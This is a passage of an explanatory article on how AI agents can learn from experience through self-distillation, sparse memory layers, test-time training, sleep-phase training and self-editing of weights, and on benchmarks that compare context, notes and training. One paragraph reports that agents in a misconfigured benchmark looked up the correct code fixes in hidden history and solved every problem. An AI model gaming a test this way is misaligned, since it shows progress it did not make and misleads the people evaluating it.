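The last row of the table suggests a way to train the model. With the article in its context, the model already behaves as it should after training, so it can act as the teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, the model answers a question without seeing the article. Training then reduces the difference between the probability it gave each possible next token and the probability the same model gives when it can see the article.

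Let *x* be the question, *y* an answer and *c* the context. Let *π*_θ(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model in training gives to the answer without the context, and *π*(*y*|*x*, *c*) the probability with it. The objective is to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

*L*(*θ*) = *D*_KL(*π*_θ(·|*x*) ‖ *π*(·|*x*, *c*)) = E[log *π*_θ(*y*|*x*) − log *π*(*y*|*x*, *c*)],

where E is the average over answers *y* that the model writes without the context. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.

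For example, suppose the agent has to report a price that the database stores as 1999. Without its note about cents, it gives $1,999 a probability of 80% and $19.99 a probability of 20%. With the note, the probabilities are 5% and 95%. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.95), or about 1.9. If training changes the probabilities without the note to 10% and 90%, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

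This largely avoids the problem with transcripts, because most tokens don't depend on the lesson. The agent is about equally likely to begin a report with "Total revenue was" whether or not it has the note, so those words hardly change the weights. The model also learns from its own answers, which is what "on-policy" means, so training corrects mistakes it actually makes and keeps it close to its previous behavior.

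Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to teach one model three skills in turn: answering chemistry questions, choosing the right software tool, and medical reasoning. The model kept each skill as it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, it quickly got worse at each skill once training moved on. In a separate test, they trained a reasoning model on medical questions whose answers included no reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, apparently because the model learned to give short answers. Self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7%.

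The method depends on how well the model learns from its context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but four points better for one with 7 billion and seven points better for one with 14 billion. Training also took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long. Some trained models began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, because the teacher had often begun its answers that way.

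These experiments gave the teacher expert solutions and accurate articles. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary conversations to future work. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method whose teacher sees feedback such as error messages instead of correct answers. This is closer to how agents work in practice, where they encounter many error messages and few expert solutions. But a teacher can learn the wrong thing from its context. If the agent concludes from one espresso machine that all prices are in cents, self-distillation will train that error into the weights.

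### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Self-distillation improves the training signal, but it can still change any weight in the network. Lin and colleagues limited which weights change. They replaced one layer in the middle of a model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in the KV cache, but both are weights that the model learned in training. For each token, the model compares a query with the keys and uses the values of the best 32 matches in each of four parallel lookups.

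A new fact therefore activates only a small part of the table. Some of the active slots do general work, however, such as helping with grammar, and the model still forgets a lot if training changes them all. The program therefore looks for slots that are active now but rarely needed otherwise. It scores slot *i* as

*c*(*i*)/Σⱼ*c*(*j*) × log((*N* + 1)/(*n*(*i*) + 1)),

where *c*(*i*) counts how often the current batch uses the slot, *N* is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and *n*(*i*) is how many of those also use the slot. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 such batches. Suppose a slot accounts for 3% of current use but every ordinary batch needs it too. Its score is 0.03 × log(1,001/1,001), which is zero. A slot with only 1% of current use that nine ordinary batches need scores 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.046. The program updates the 500 slots with the highest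 scores and freezes everything else.

After the model learned the 1,000 trivia facts, Lin and colleagues tested it on other questions it had been able to answer before.

| Method | Loss of old knowledge |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

With the sparse method, the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods. It also forgot much less in a second test, in which it learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages.

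The model was small, with 1.3 billion weights, and its developers had built in the memory layer before its original training. Most models have no such layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing models and again reports rapid learning with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning severely damaged the models' mathematical reasoning. In both papers, the models learned facts, and a few hundred slots could hold a rule like "prices are in cents". Neither paper tested a skill like video editing, which may depend on changes throughout the network.

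### Test-time training

Sparse memory fine-tuning and self-distillation both need a separate round of training. In test-time training, the model learns while it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use it to replace most of a long KV cache. In their model, attention reaches back only about 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the program takes a gradient step that would have made the model better at predicting them:

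*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − *η* × (average gradient over the latest 1,000 tokens).

The program changes only some of the weights in the last quarter of the network. It keeps frozen layers next to the ones that change, to preserve what the model learned before.

An ordinary model gains little from such updates because its training did not prepare it for them. Tandon and colleagues therefore use meta-learning. During the original training, the model updates itself on a text while the training program measures its loss, then adjusts the starting weights so that the updates help more next time.

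In a test with 760 million weights and a context of 8,000 tokens, the method reached a loss of 2.805, compared with 2.827 for full attention, the standard design in which every token can draw on all the earlier ones. On average, this gives the correct next token about 2% more probability. With 3 billion weights, the method had a lower loss than full attention at every position in texts of 128,000 tokens, although the difference was small near the end. It also processed those texts 2.7 times as fast. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, an article by the researchers, reports that the method is 35 times as fast for 2 million tokens, since its work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

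The method does much worse at recalling exact details. Tandon and colleagues hid a pass key in long texts and asked for it at the end.

| Length of text (tokens) | Share of text within reach of attention | Recall with full attention | Recall with test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 100% | 13% |
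| 128,000 | 6% | 99% | 6% |

The model's recall closely follows the share of the text that attention can still reach, so the weight updates apparently stored almost none of the pass keys. When the hidden item was a long identifier in a 128,000-token text, the model recalled it 3% of the time, versus 64% with full attention.

A model can have a low average loss and still recall details poorly, because most words in a book depend on its subject, style and characters, and hardly any depend on a number mentioned once. After reading the shop's correspondence, such a model might write letters in the owner's tone but get the order numbers wrong. NVIDIA's article recommends keeping retrieval as a notepad for details.

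The meta-learning phase of test-time training is also 3.4 times slower than standard training on short contexts. The model starts each new text from the same initial weights, so it loses what it learned in one session unless the program saves the updated copy. Updating on every token may be wasteful. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the model picks out the relevant passages, and the program trains it only on those.

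### Sleep-phase training

In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented a design in which a model alternates between taking in new information and processing what it has learned. In the design described in *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), different layers of the model learn at different speeds. Fast layers pick up new information quickly but soon overwrite it, while slow layers rarely change. The model sleeps just before a fast layer's next update.

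The sleep starts with consolidation. The program computes the fast layer's update but doesn't apply it yet. It then adds a small set of new weights to the next slower layer and trains only those, until the model with the pending update behaves like the model without it. Finally, it applies the update. The slow layer's older weights stay frozen during consolidation, so the transfer can't overwrite them, but the number of weights in use grows with each sleep.

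The second stage is rehearsal, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, though it changes weights instead of notes. The model writes practice texts based on what it has recently read, and the program mixes in some unrelated knowledge by sending part of the computation through randomly chosen parts of the network. The program keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy does better on a test, the model receives a reward for writing that text, so over time it learns to write texts that are more useful for training.

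Behrouz and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about passages it had studied but could no longer see. For single passages, its accuracy was 31.9% before training and 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Their full method, which includes rehearsal on practice texts the model writes itself, reached 48.9%, but only 35.7% without the rehearsal. SEAL, an earlier method that also trains a model on its own texts, reached 46.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the practice texts, and the rest of the design added about two points over SEAL.

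Consolidation contributed more when a model learned to translate two unfamiliar languages one after the other. A model that relied only on its context lost most of what it had gained. With three stages of consolidation, the model did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. On problems from three mathematics contests, a model with 8 billion weights improved by 5.4, 0.9 and 3.7 points. The sleep method also solved 80% of a set of eight visual puzzles, compared with SEAL's 72.5%, a difference of less than one puzzle.

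These models were small, with 1 to 8 billion weights. Rehearsal also needs a test of whether a copy has improved. The questions about each passage provided one, but the shop has no such test for a refund decision. If the model graded its own practice instead, it could reinforce its mistakes.

### A model that edits its own weights

All the methods so far use gradients. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He et al., 2026) instead lets a model choose the changes by reasoning about them. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, had access to a copy of its own weights and to its graded answers on practice math problems. It could write programs to examine and change the weights, and could run itself 20 times to measure the effect. The software blocked gradients and optimizers.

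In one session, the model found that most of its answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its internal states on finished and unfinished answers and identified a direction *u* along which they differed. It then reduced one layer's output along that direction by 5%, using *W* ← *W* − 0.05*uu*ᵀ*W*. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a later session, it raised one type of timing parameter by 0.5 throughout the network and gained 6.6 points on 490 new problems, with fewer unfinished answers. On one of the problems, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times before reaching the token limit.

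Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, after which the copy couldn't solve any problems. The model found the matrix and limited its extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The model had also changed 19 healthy matrices. When Fan and colleagues applied only its change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%. Because the model making the repair was undamaged, the experiment doesn't show that a damaged model can repair itself.

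Model size seems to affect the outcome, at least in this one family. The model with 2 billion weights never managed to make an edit. The models with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights and ruined their own performance, although the 4-billion model eventually undid its changes.

The result is impressive, but it isn't yet the kind of learning from experience that the shop needs. The model gained no new facts, and it improved mostly by finishing more answers to problems it could already solve. In the eight sessions that included the best result, it withdrew its edit five times. Each session started from the original weights, so accuracy rose through better separate attempts rather than lessons that built on each other. The model could identify wrong practice answers only because the researchers' program had graded them. One advantage over gradient descent is that each edit is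 a short program that a person can read and undo.

### Separate weights for each user

No frontier product is known to update its model's weights for each user. As of June 2026, Patel had not seen any model learn different things for different users while deployed. *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of ways to store memories in parameters, but reports that most deployed systems still supply this information as text. A company could be updating weights for each user without saying so, but that seems unlikely, since customers would probably pay for such a feature.

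The experiments also used models much smaller than those at the frontier. The largest, in the self-editing experiment, had 27 billion weights, and no other experiment used a model with more than 14 billion. Larger models may well benefit more from self-distillation, since they learn better from context. It is harder to predict from these results whether they would also forget less.

Storage is probably not the main obstacle. In Lin and colleagues' model, learning one fact updates 500 slots of 1,024 numbers each, or about 1 MB at two bytes per number. The entire table would take up about 2 GB, compared with 140 GB for the weights of Llama 3 70B.

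Testing would be much harder if each customer's model learned separately. A developer can examine one new model for weeks before releasing it to everybody. If a million customers each had a model that changed overnight, the developer would have to check every morning that none of them had lost an old ability or picked up a harmful habit. Mistakes would also be harder to undo in weights than in notes. If the agent learned a wrong rule through a weight update in January and the shop notices in March, the shop can restore a copy saved before the update, but the agent then has to relearn everything else from those two months.

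## Experiments that compare context, notes and weight updates

An agent can store what it learns in its context, its notes or its weights. A fair comparison would give the same agent the same experience in each form, with the same budget, and measure how much it improves. Nobody has yet published such a comparison with a leading model. But researchers have measured how much agents gain from context and notes, and how well training can replace a text in the context.

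### Why recall is not enough

Many memory tests examine an agent on text it has already seen. In MemoryAgentBench, for example, an agent receives a long history piece by piece, then answers questions that require it to find facts, apply examples, understand the history as a whole or use the latest version of a fact. It can answer many of these by searching the history. Even the part meant to test learning is close to retrieval, because the examples the agent needs are in the text.

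The question in a recall test also reminds the agent what to look for. The shop's agent might correctly answer "Does the database store prices in cents or dollars?" and still report revenue a hundred times too high, because a request for a revenue report doesn't mention units. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* lists abilities beyond memorizing, such as updating old beliefs, combining new facts with prior knowledge, and bringing up a fact that is only implicitly relevant. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* adds that testing a memory once, offline, doesn't show how it changes as the agent reorganizes and forgets things.

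MemoryArena tests whether agents can use what they remember. An agent works through a series of sessions in shopping, travel planning, mathematics or physics, and later sessions depend on earlier ones. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) compared how a model with 30 billion weights did on MemoryArena and on a recall test. Reinforcement learning on isolated tasks improved the model's recall slightly, but the share of physics tasks it completed fell from 35% to 25%. Training on sequences of tasks raised that share to 55%. The model had the full history in its context each time, so these differences came from how it used the history.

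### Gain

*Continual Learning Bench* also measures gain, because a high score on a later task doesn't show that the system learned from earlier ones. It runs each system twice on the same problems, once keeping what the system has accumulated and once resetting it before every problem. The gain is the first score minus the second.

The same gain means more to an agent that had little room to improve. Normalized gain takes this into account:

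normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

Suppose an agent scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0. It gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalized gain is 25%. An agent that improved from 0.80 to 0.95 would also gain 0.15, but its normalized gain would be 75%. If experience makes the agent worse, the gain is negative.

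### Six domains with something to discover

The tasks in *Continual Learning Bench*, published in June 2026, have a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training. Two or three experts in each field checked that the task was realistic and that experience should help.

| Task | Problems | What the agent can discover | What changes during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | What abbreviated columns mean and which units they use | A migration halfway through |
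| Software bugs | 19 | Where the important code is and how to test it | A switch to a second code base |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels are in use, even when silent | More channels become active |
| Patient survival | 20 | Which traits predict survival | Five studies with different variables and biases |
| Poker | 120 | The opponent's fixed strategy | Four changes of opponent |
| Furniture sales | 12 | How demand grows by product and city | The visible store and the data format |

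The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but did not pair every model with every memory system. The simplest system kept the whole history in the context. Another gave the model a notepad, which it rewrote as it worked. Mem0 extracted memories automatically and loaded the ten most relevant. ACE kept a playbook and revised it after each problem. Claude Code and Codex each worked in one long conversation and compacted it when it grew too long.

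Sonnet 4.6 with full context had the highest normalized gain, 25.4%, and cost $30 for all six tasks. With a notepad, the same model gained 18.2% and cost $32. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with full context and cost $18. With ACE, it gained only 8.6% and cost $63, the most of any setup.

*Continual Learning Bench* concludes that plain context beats systems built for memory. Its results support this for ACE and for the notepads with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad gained more than full context (9.4% against 6.2%), and Mem0 with GPT-5.4 matched full context in gain (20.2%) and cost. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 gained 23.9%, within the margin of error of the best result.

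The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The normalized gain on each task follows from the published scores:

| Task | Full context, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 25% | 44% | 11% | 7% |
| Software bugs | 23% | 6% | 8% | 18% |
| Radio monitoring | 24% | 35% | 23% | 0% |
| Patient survival | 7% | −13% | 16% | 13% |
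| Poker | 3% | 7% | −25% | 0% |
| Furniture sales | 71% | 65% | 75% | 13% |
| Average | 25.4% | 23.9% | 18.2% | 8.6% |

Poker accounts for more than half of the notepad's deficit. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) when it played each of the 120 hands afresh, but 115 when it kept notes on its opponents. Without poker, the notepad's gain would be 27%, compared with 30% for full context. Notes about one opponent may have misled the model about the next, but the scores don't show why it won less with notes.

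A method can show a fairly good gain and still perform poorly, as the notepad did on patient survival. Its forecasts were worse than predicting the study's average survival for every group, with or without notes, but they were much worse without notes. The researchers also ran each baseline only once. On furniture sales, the notepad and full context earned almost the same total, 10.07 and 10.02 out of 12, and their gains differ mostly because their baselines do. Differences of a few points in gain therefore mean little, and gain is best read alongside the score.

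### Early beliefs that persist

The database task contains almost the same trap as the shop's database. Its database stores electronics prices in cents but prices for office products and musical instruments in dollars. An agent that learns "prices are in cents" from electronics will get the other prices wrong.

After 20 questions, the program changes the database by adding a column with updated prices for electronics and leaving the old column in place. An agent that reuses its old query gets a plausible but outdated number and no error message. In a talk on *Continual Learning Bench*, project leader Parth Asawa said that the program notifies the model of the migration and reports when an answer is wrong. Leading systems still often held on to early, incorrect beliefs.

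A correct answer scores 1 − *q*/15, where *q* is the number of exploratory queries, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that knows the right column and needs one query scores 0.93. An agent that knows nothing and needs five queries scores 0.67. An agent that confidently uses the old column scores 0, so an outdated belief lowers its score more than having no memory does.

Asawa guesses that agents with memory files may adapt more slowly because they are confident in what they have written down, though he says the failures need closer study. His guess fits the shop's situation, where a bare note about cents would not show that the agent had checked only one row.

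Agents can also abandon a belief too easily. In the sales task, one agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. In the next round it decided that it had underestimated demand for the same bed, and forecast growth of about 16% a year, to 580 by 2040. The only feedback in between was an overall score for 75 forecasts, which had fallen from 0.945 to 0.936. The agent couldn't tell from that score whether its forecast for one bed was too high or too low.

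### Newer models and newer benchmarks

As of November 25, 2026, the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released stronger models. Some figures had changed since June. Claude Code and full context with Sonnet 4.6 were tied at a gain of 24.1%, and the gain for the notepad with GPT-5.4 had doubled from 7.8% to 15.6%. Anthropic's own memory experiments suggest that newer models can get much more from notes than these systems did.

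None of the 12 systems updates its weights, so the benchmark compares only systems that rely on text and doesn't show whether training would do better. Asawa gave a shortage of computing hardware as one reason for leaving out weight updates, and doubted that many existing methods could learn well enough for realistic tasks. He still expects weight updates to work better in the long run, once developers train models from the start to learn.

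*SCLATE* (2026) covers more combinations, running Claude Code, Codex and Hermes with their own memory or an external memory system across ten models. The models differed widely in how they used the same memory, so a result for ACE with GPT-5.4 may not hold for ACE with another model. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on office work with documents and working software. In its main setting, an agent must pass each level to unlock the next.

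### Ordinary tasks, one after another

Asawa warns against building a test of learning by stringing together existing problems, because solving one problem from a mathematics contest hardly helps with the next. Even an agent with a good memory might gain nothing from such a sequence. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues test whether agents accumulate reusable experience and avoid interference from experience that doesn't apply. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) reports that AgentCL controls the order and content of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning, and tests whether agents can combine lessons from several earlier tasks. Comparing an agent's results on these sequences with its results on simple strings of tasks helps show whether a failure to improve is due to the agent or the tasks.

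A memory helps only if the right part of it reaches the agent. In the Continual-ARC puzzles, the stored rule reached the agent on only 40 of 154 occasions (26%). Suppose that every stored rule is correct and that having the rule raises the agent's chance of solving a puzzle from 40% to 90%. If the agent always received the rule, its normalized gain would be 83%. If it received the rule 26% of the time, its success rate would rise only to 53%, a normalized gain of 22%.

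Froger and colleagues strung ordinary tasks together, because that is how people use agents, and tested whether a long session helps or hurts. In their version of GAIA2, an agent acts as a personal assistant on a simulated phone and completes up to 20 tasks in one session. In their version of SWE-Bench Pro, it fixes up to 40 issues in one code base. The test program restores the right version of the code before each issue, but the agent keeps its conversation and its own files. The context window was 200,000 tokens, and the conversation was summarized when it filled up.

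On average, Opus 4.6 scored within 1.7 points of its result with a fresh start for every task, and GPT-5.4 within 0.3 points. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. By the usual measure, experience either didn't help these agents or made them worse. But all three also wrote 20 to 60% fewer tokens, and on software issues they opened about a quarter to a third fewer files. The database and software tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* reward fewer steps as well as correct answers, so the same savings would count as a gain there. The agents aren't necessarily cheaper to run, though, because the model has to process a longer history at every step.

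An agent can also become less reliable while its average score barely changes. GPT-5.4's average on SWE-Bench Pro fell by only 0.2 points in long sessions, but the share of issues it fixed in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

Some failures came from reusing work without checking it. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. On a phone with more contacts, the script leaves out the rest without warning. The agent kept the script in its files and used it again in later tasks. Across 1,574 runs, agents with scripts that stopped at a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for agents whose scripts checked that they had everything, though the two groups' tasks may also have differed. An agent could make the same kind of error with the shop's espresso machine if it turned the rule about cents into a script.

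Scores were worse with a larger context window. With room for a million tokens, sessions kept up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, and scores on SWE-Bench Pro fell below the fresh-start results by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Full context succeeded on *Continual Learning Bench*, probably because almost every earlier problem in that benchmark is relevant to the next one, while the transcript of 39 earlier bug fixes is mostly irrelevant to the 40th.

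An agent can also learn something its developers didn't want it to. In an early run, Froger and colleagues had set up the software environment incorrectly, and agents found they could look up the correct fixes in the hidden history of the code. By the third task they were solving every problem. If a benchmark had measured only gain, this would have looked like excellent learning.

### Training an agent to use its history

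Froger and colleagues then tried to fix the losses by training the 30-billion-weight model. They gave it about 100,000 tokens of an earlier session, in which only about a quarter of the tasks had succeeded, and had it continue with six new tasks. Its reward for each task depended on how well it did that task and, to a smaller extent, on how well it did the later ones. All the training tasks were phone-assistant tasks, but the results below are for software issues.

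| Training | Issues fixed, fresh start | Issues fixed, long session | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | −37% |
| Isolated tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −41% |
| Isolated tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −12% |
| Six-task sequences, no earlier history | 47.6% | 36.9% | −20% |
| Six-task sequences after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% | −12% |

Training after a long history brought most of the improvement. Adding sequences made little further difference to accuracy, but the model wrote 21 to 41% fewer tokens than with the long history alone. It also checked its work more, running tests 2.7 times per issue in long sessions, compared with about 1.1 times for the untrained model.

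The gain was still negative, so the model would have done better to start each issue afresh. But it had learned to handle its own history better, and it applied that skill to a kind of work it had not trained on, even though the training had taught it nothing about the code bases.

### The same facts in context and in weights

To compare context with training directly, researchers have to give the model the same information both ways. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) put invented facts, which the model couldn't already know, either in the context or in the training data. They then asked questions that required the model to reverse a statement or draw a simple conclusion. Models generally did better with the facts in context, although fine-tuned models could handle some reversals when the facts were part of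 a larger structure.

For example, a model trained on the sentence "The blue mugs come from Hartley" may complete that sentence correctly but fail when somebody asks which products Hartley supplies. A model that reads the sentence in its context can usually do both. Lampinen and colleagues partly fixed this by letting the model reason about the facts in context first and adding its conclusions to the training data. The trained model then generalized better, because the data already stated some of the connections between the facts.

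Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, developed this idea into a general method for storing a text's content in a model's weights. The model reads the text and writes questions the text would help answer. It then trains by self-distillation to answer them without the text. Training changes only small additions to the network, which are new units in one version and low-rank changes like LoRA's in the other. For agent tasks, the questions come from the environment, and the model trains only on successful attempts.

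Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the text's benefit remained after they removed it:

share recovered = (score after training − original score) / (score with the text − original score).

This has the same form as normalized gain, but uses the model's own score with the text instead of the maximum. They also measured how much of its performance on other tasks the model kept. The models tested had between 4 and 120 billion weights, and the ranges below cover both versions of the method.

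| What the text taught | Model | Share recovered | Other performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice for a household game, ALFWorld | Qwen2.5 | 128–133% | about 88% |
| The same | GPT-OSS-120B | 101–104% | 94–95% |
| How to use 15 new programming packages | Qwen2.5 | 66–74% | 98–99% |
| 50 changed facts, one after another | Qwen2.5-14B | 81–89% | 97–100% |

The method did much better than earlier ways of writing text into weights. The best alternative recovered 41% on the programming packages and 28.5% on the 50 facts. The method also caused little forgetting. In the version that adds new units, the share recovered fell by 2.4 points between when each fact was learned and the end of the sequence.

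For facts and documentation, though, the model did better with the text itself. The 50 facts took up at most 141 tokens each, so all of them would fit into about 7,000 tokens. At Fable 5.2's price for cached tokens, that costs roughly a seventh of a cent per call, so a firm with 50 facts doesn't need to train the model on them. Training would make more sense for a collection too large for the context, but it might also recover less of it. GPT-OSS-20B recovered more than 90% when it learned one programming package at a time, but only 45 to 59% when it learned all 15 together.

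On ALFWorld, the trained models did better than models given written advice. This is the best evidence that training can teach an agent something that written advice doesn't. However, the comparison wasn't quite equal, because the advice was a short summary of earlier attempts, while the trained models learned from the full text of successful ones. A fairer test would also put a few complete attempts in the context.

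The method also failed on some tasks. In τ²-Bench, a test of customer service, GPT-OSS-20B completed 60.3% of tasks without advice and 64.7% with it. After training, the model completed 62.0% with one version of the method and 56.3% with the other. On ALFWorld, a household game, the two versions raised the model's score about equally, but the model kept 95% of its performance on other tasks with one version and only 23% with the other. Testing only on ALFWorld would not have revealed this difference.

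Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, tried to store the contents of English Wikipedia in weights. They attached a separate memory network with 1.54 billion weights to Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion, and kept Mistral frozen. For each Wikipedia passage, a keyword search found related text, and Mistral predicted the passage with that text in its context. The memory network learned to add the improvement from having the text to the predictions Mistral made without it. Training made one pass through Wikipedia.

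The researchers then asked 38,627 factual questions and scored the answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

| Method | Common facts | Rare facts | Questions that combine facts | Average over five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.5 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 32.8 |
| Keyword search and reading | 31.9 | 25.9 | 26.3 | 29.5 |
| LoRA | 38.7 | 26.5 | 25.3 | 33.6 |
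| Memory network | 39.7 | 26.9 | 26.3 | 34.5 |

The memory network scored five points higher than retrieval on average, almost entirely because retrieval made the model worse at common facts. The two methods performed equally well on questions that combine several facts. A recent agent that can search repeatedly and ignore irrelevant results would be a much stronger baseline than a small 2023 model that reads whatever one keyword search returns.

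The improvement over the original model was small. Counting only exact matches, the memory network corrected 704 wrong answers and made 381 right ones wrong, a net gain of 323 answers, or 0.8% of the questions. An earlier memory network, which learned to imitate a retrieval system directly, corrected 633 and made 482 wrong. The new method improved on it mainly by overriding fewer correct answers. Similarly, the best notes in an agent's memory don't interfere when they aren't needed. The network is also smaller than the search index, at about 3 GB with two bytes per weight, compared with 16.7 GB.

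### Can either replace the other?

Some researchers argue that agents need to learn through both text and weight updates because each does something the other can't. An agent can store a new fact as text at once, while training can improve the model's abilities. On this view, an agent should use text for rapid learning and change its weights slowly, once it has enough experience to learn something general.

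*Panini* (2026) keeps the model frozen and stores new information outside it. In support of this design, it cites people with damage to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of events. The best-known patient, Henry Molaison, could no longer form such memories after an operation in 1953, but he kept most of his older knowledge. He also got better with practice at tracing a shape he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practicing. His case shows that the human brain can learn skills without remembering events, and so has more than one kind of memory, but an AI agent may not need the same division.

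The experiments support half of the argument quite well, namely that weights are a poor replacement for text when an agent needs particular facts. In most of the experiments, training recovered only part of what the model could do with the text in its context, and sometimes it affected unrelated abilities. An agent that has to know the shop's current return policy should therefore read the policy rather than rely on training.

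Whether text can replace weight changes is less clear. Froger and colleagues found that neither a larger context window nor earlier summaries fixed the problems of long sessions, while training greatly reduced them. So some of the ability to use a memory has to be in the weights. But a developer can train that ability once, before release, and give it to every customer, so the shop's agent may not need to change its own weights on the job. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost little accuracy in ordinary long sessions without changing their weights.

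The ALFWorld results are better evidence for learning on the job, since the lessons came from that environment. But the household game is simple, and the customer-service results were much weaker. A more demanding test would run one leading model on *Continual Learning Bench* and compare full context, notes, and regular training on its own attempts, with the same budget for each. The database migration would be especially useful because it would show whether a belief about a price column is harder to drop once training has put it into the weights.

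## Whether frequent model releases amount to continual learning

Most people receive weight updates only when a developer replaces one model with another. Someone who has used the same coding agent since the summer of 2025 has had a better model every few months, without writing a note or training anything. These releases bring lasting improvement, so they may already qualify as continual learning, depending on whose experience produced the improvement and who keeps it.

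### Release dates and knowledge cutoffs

OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers lists GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, GPT-5.1 on November 13, GPT-5.2 on December 11, GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, GPT-5.5 on April 24, GPT-5.6 on July 9 and GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The gaps between releases ranged from 28 to 98 days and averaged 65. Google has released new versions of Flash, its cheaper line of models, even more often. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates Gemini 3.6 Flash to July 21, 2026, 3.7 Flash to August 13 and 3.8 Flash to September 2.

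Performance can rise a lot within weeks. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model scored 65.3% on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, up from 48.6% for its predecessor, released 23 days earlier. Some changes come from users' complaints. Google says 3.6 Flash fixed the previous version's tendency to write too much, which developers had complained about. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for its Copilot edit suggestions, partly to fix specific problems that developers have reported. Users' bad experiences therefore lead to better models, but an engineer has to decide which problems to act on.

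A new release doesn't necessarily have more recent training data. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Google's *Gemini models* page gives January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google gives the same month for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the previous generation. The later models were more capable, but their training data ended no later than their predecessors'.

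Models are usually released about four months after their cutoff. The gaps below are measured from the end of the cutoff month. The dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and the other companies' model pages.

| Model | Training data up to | Released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 42 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 18 weeks |
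| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | July 21, 2026 | 16 weeks |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026 | August 13, 2026 | 19 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 18 weeks |

Google DeepMind warns that the knowledge of 3.7 Flash may stop at January 2025 in some domains, a year and a half before its release. Gemini 4 Argon reportedly has data up to March 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30, and Google opened it to everyone on October 13, which would put 28 weeks between the data cutoff and general release. Anthropic's gap has been shorter lately. Sonnet 5.5 came out in September with a June 2026 cutoff.

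If a developer released a model every nine weeks, each with an 18-week gap between its training cutoff and its release, the newest model's knowledge would always be between 18 and 27 weeks out of date. This hardly matters for public events, because an agent can search the web for them, but it can't learn how the shop's database stores prices that way.

### What users' sessions contribute

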